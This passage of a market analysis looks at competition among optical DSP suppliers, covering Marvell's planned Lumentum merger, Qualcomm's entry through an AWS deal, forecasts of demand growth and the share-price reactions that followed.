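Marvell's purchase of Lumentum, agreed in November 2026 and due to close in the first half of 2028, would give it lasers and a module maker, Cloud Light. Marvell would then sell DSPs to companies that compete with its own subsidiary.

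TrendForce considers the merger especially risky for Chinese module makers, because they rely heavily on Marvell's DSPs and on lasers from companies such as Lumentum. Semiconductor Today reports that the combined company could restrict the supply of lasers, sell them only with its DSPs, or serve its own module business first. TrendForce expects China's regulators to consider these risks when they review the merger. The regulators could demand promises of continued supply, which would make module makers less anxious to find another DSP.

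Liu asks whether module makers will start to move orders away from Marvell, and suggests that rival DSP makers have until 2028 to win them over. A module maker that began work on a Qualcomm DSP in November 2026 would finish one to two years of testing between November 2027 and November 2028, so module makers would need to start soon to have an alternative ready when the merger closes.

Broadcom is the most obvious alternative because its DSPs are already widely used, but it also makes lasers. Qualcomm and Credo could present themselves as more neutral DSP suppliers. Qualcomm is already working with one module maker, TeraHop, that has also used Marvell's DSPs. Finet notes that American export controls apply to Marvell and Broadcom as American companies. Qualcomm is also American, so switching to it wouldn't remove the risk of those controls for Chinese module makers.

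The merger could equally make Marvell a stronger competitor. It would bring lasers, DSPs and switch chips into one company, so its engineers could test them together before a customer bought them. TrendForce thinks this could reduce cloud companies' reliance on Broadcom. Han (2026), in *Why Marvell's Lumentum deal could send more AI optics orders to Taiwan*, reports that industry sources in Taiwan expect more orders for component makers there. TrendForce's analysis, as Semiconductor Today reports it, doesn't mention Qualcomm. Two months after the Amazon deal, TrendForce still described competition in optical links mainly as Marvell against Broadcom.

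### Growth in demand

Demand is growing so quickly that Qualcomm could succeed without taking existing business from its rivals. Cignal AI reports that revenue from optical components for data centers doubled to $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Shipments of 1.6T modules grew 50 percent from one quarter to the next. Vlad Kozlov, head of the research firm LightCounting, expected shipments of PAM4 optical DSPs to more than triple by 2029, according to a Marvell release carried by TeleInfoToday.

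If shipments triple, a supplier can lose a lot of market share and still grow. Suppose a hypothetical company sells 60 of every 100 DSPs today. If its share falls to 40 percent, it will sell 120 of every 300. Its sales would decline only if its share fell below 20 percent.

Analysts at Barclays made a similar case for Marvell before the Amazon deal. According to GMT8 Press, they expected Marvell's general optical business to grow about 90 percent over the current year and the next, even if Broadcom took some of its market share. They also calculated that Marvell could still earn about $5 a share if it lost all its orders from Microsoft and its unit sales to Amazon didn't grow, though they thought those assumptions were too pessimistic.

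Growth also reduces the disadvantage of Qualcomm's late start. If 1.6T shipments rose by 50 percent every quarter in 2026 and totalled 10 million for the year, about 1.2 million would ship in the first three months and 4.2 million in the last three, when Qualcomm expected its first revenue from Amazon. Actual growth is surely less regular, but most of the 1.6T modules that AWS will ever buy have probably not been made yet.

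DSP makers may still not get good prices. If several of them plan production for the same expected orders, they may have to cut prices to sell what they make. Nvidia's own DSPs will take some of the demand. Co-packaged optics, which need no separate DSP, could take more. Cignal AI expects only modest deployment in 2026 but tens of millions of ports a year by 2030. A laser shortage could also limit how many modules manufacturers can build, and then a DSP maker could gain sales only by taking them from a rival.

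### Share prices and rivals' statements

Qualcomm's shares rose on the morning of 8 September. Rooprai reported a gain of more than 7 percent in early trading, and Lilly reported one of over 5 percent shortly after the announcement. Neither figure shows where the shares closed. If the shares had been trading near the warrant's price of $161.26, Qualcomm was worth about $173 billion, and a rise of 5 to 7 percent added roughly $9 billion to $12 billion.

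That gain reflected the whole agreement, and the custom chips probably account for most of it. Optics alone would probably not justify such a rise. The earlier, generous estimate put optical sales to Amazon at $10 billion over ten years, but that is revenue, not profit, and investors value later income less than immediate income.

The reports by Rooprai and Lilly give no share-price moves for Marvell, Broadcom, Credo or Astera Labs. Even a sharp fall in Marvell's shares would have been hard to interpret, since Marvell also helps AWS with custom AI chips and investors could have been worried about those. Moves in Credo's and Astera Labs' shares would be easier to interpret because both companies sell connectivity products and don't design AI accelerators. But both depend more on copper than on optical DSPs, so a small change in their share prices would still be weak evidence of Qualcomm's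 chances in fibre.

On 9 September, Marvell announced the products it would show at an industry event the following week. Marvell (2026) called its connectivity range the industry's most comprehensive and promoted Photonic Fabric and a new switch chip with 102 terabits per second of capacity. It didn't mention Qualcomm or AWS. Companies normally prepare for such events well in advance, so the release is not evidence that Marvell was responding to the deal.

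Later movements in Marvell's share price are even harder to connect with Qualcomm because of the Lumentum merger. Liu wrote in November that the premium Marvell was offering had shrunk, which in an all-stock takeover usually means the buyer's shares have fallen.

Any effect will take longer to appear in revenue, because a rival that loses a place in AWS's next module design continues to ship parts for the current one, perhaps for a year or more. Credo's $407 million quarter came before the agreement, and its fast growth since fiscal 2025 shows only that demand was already strong when Qualcomm arrived.
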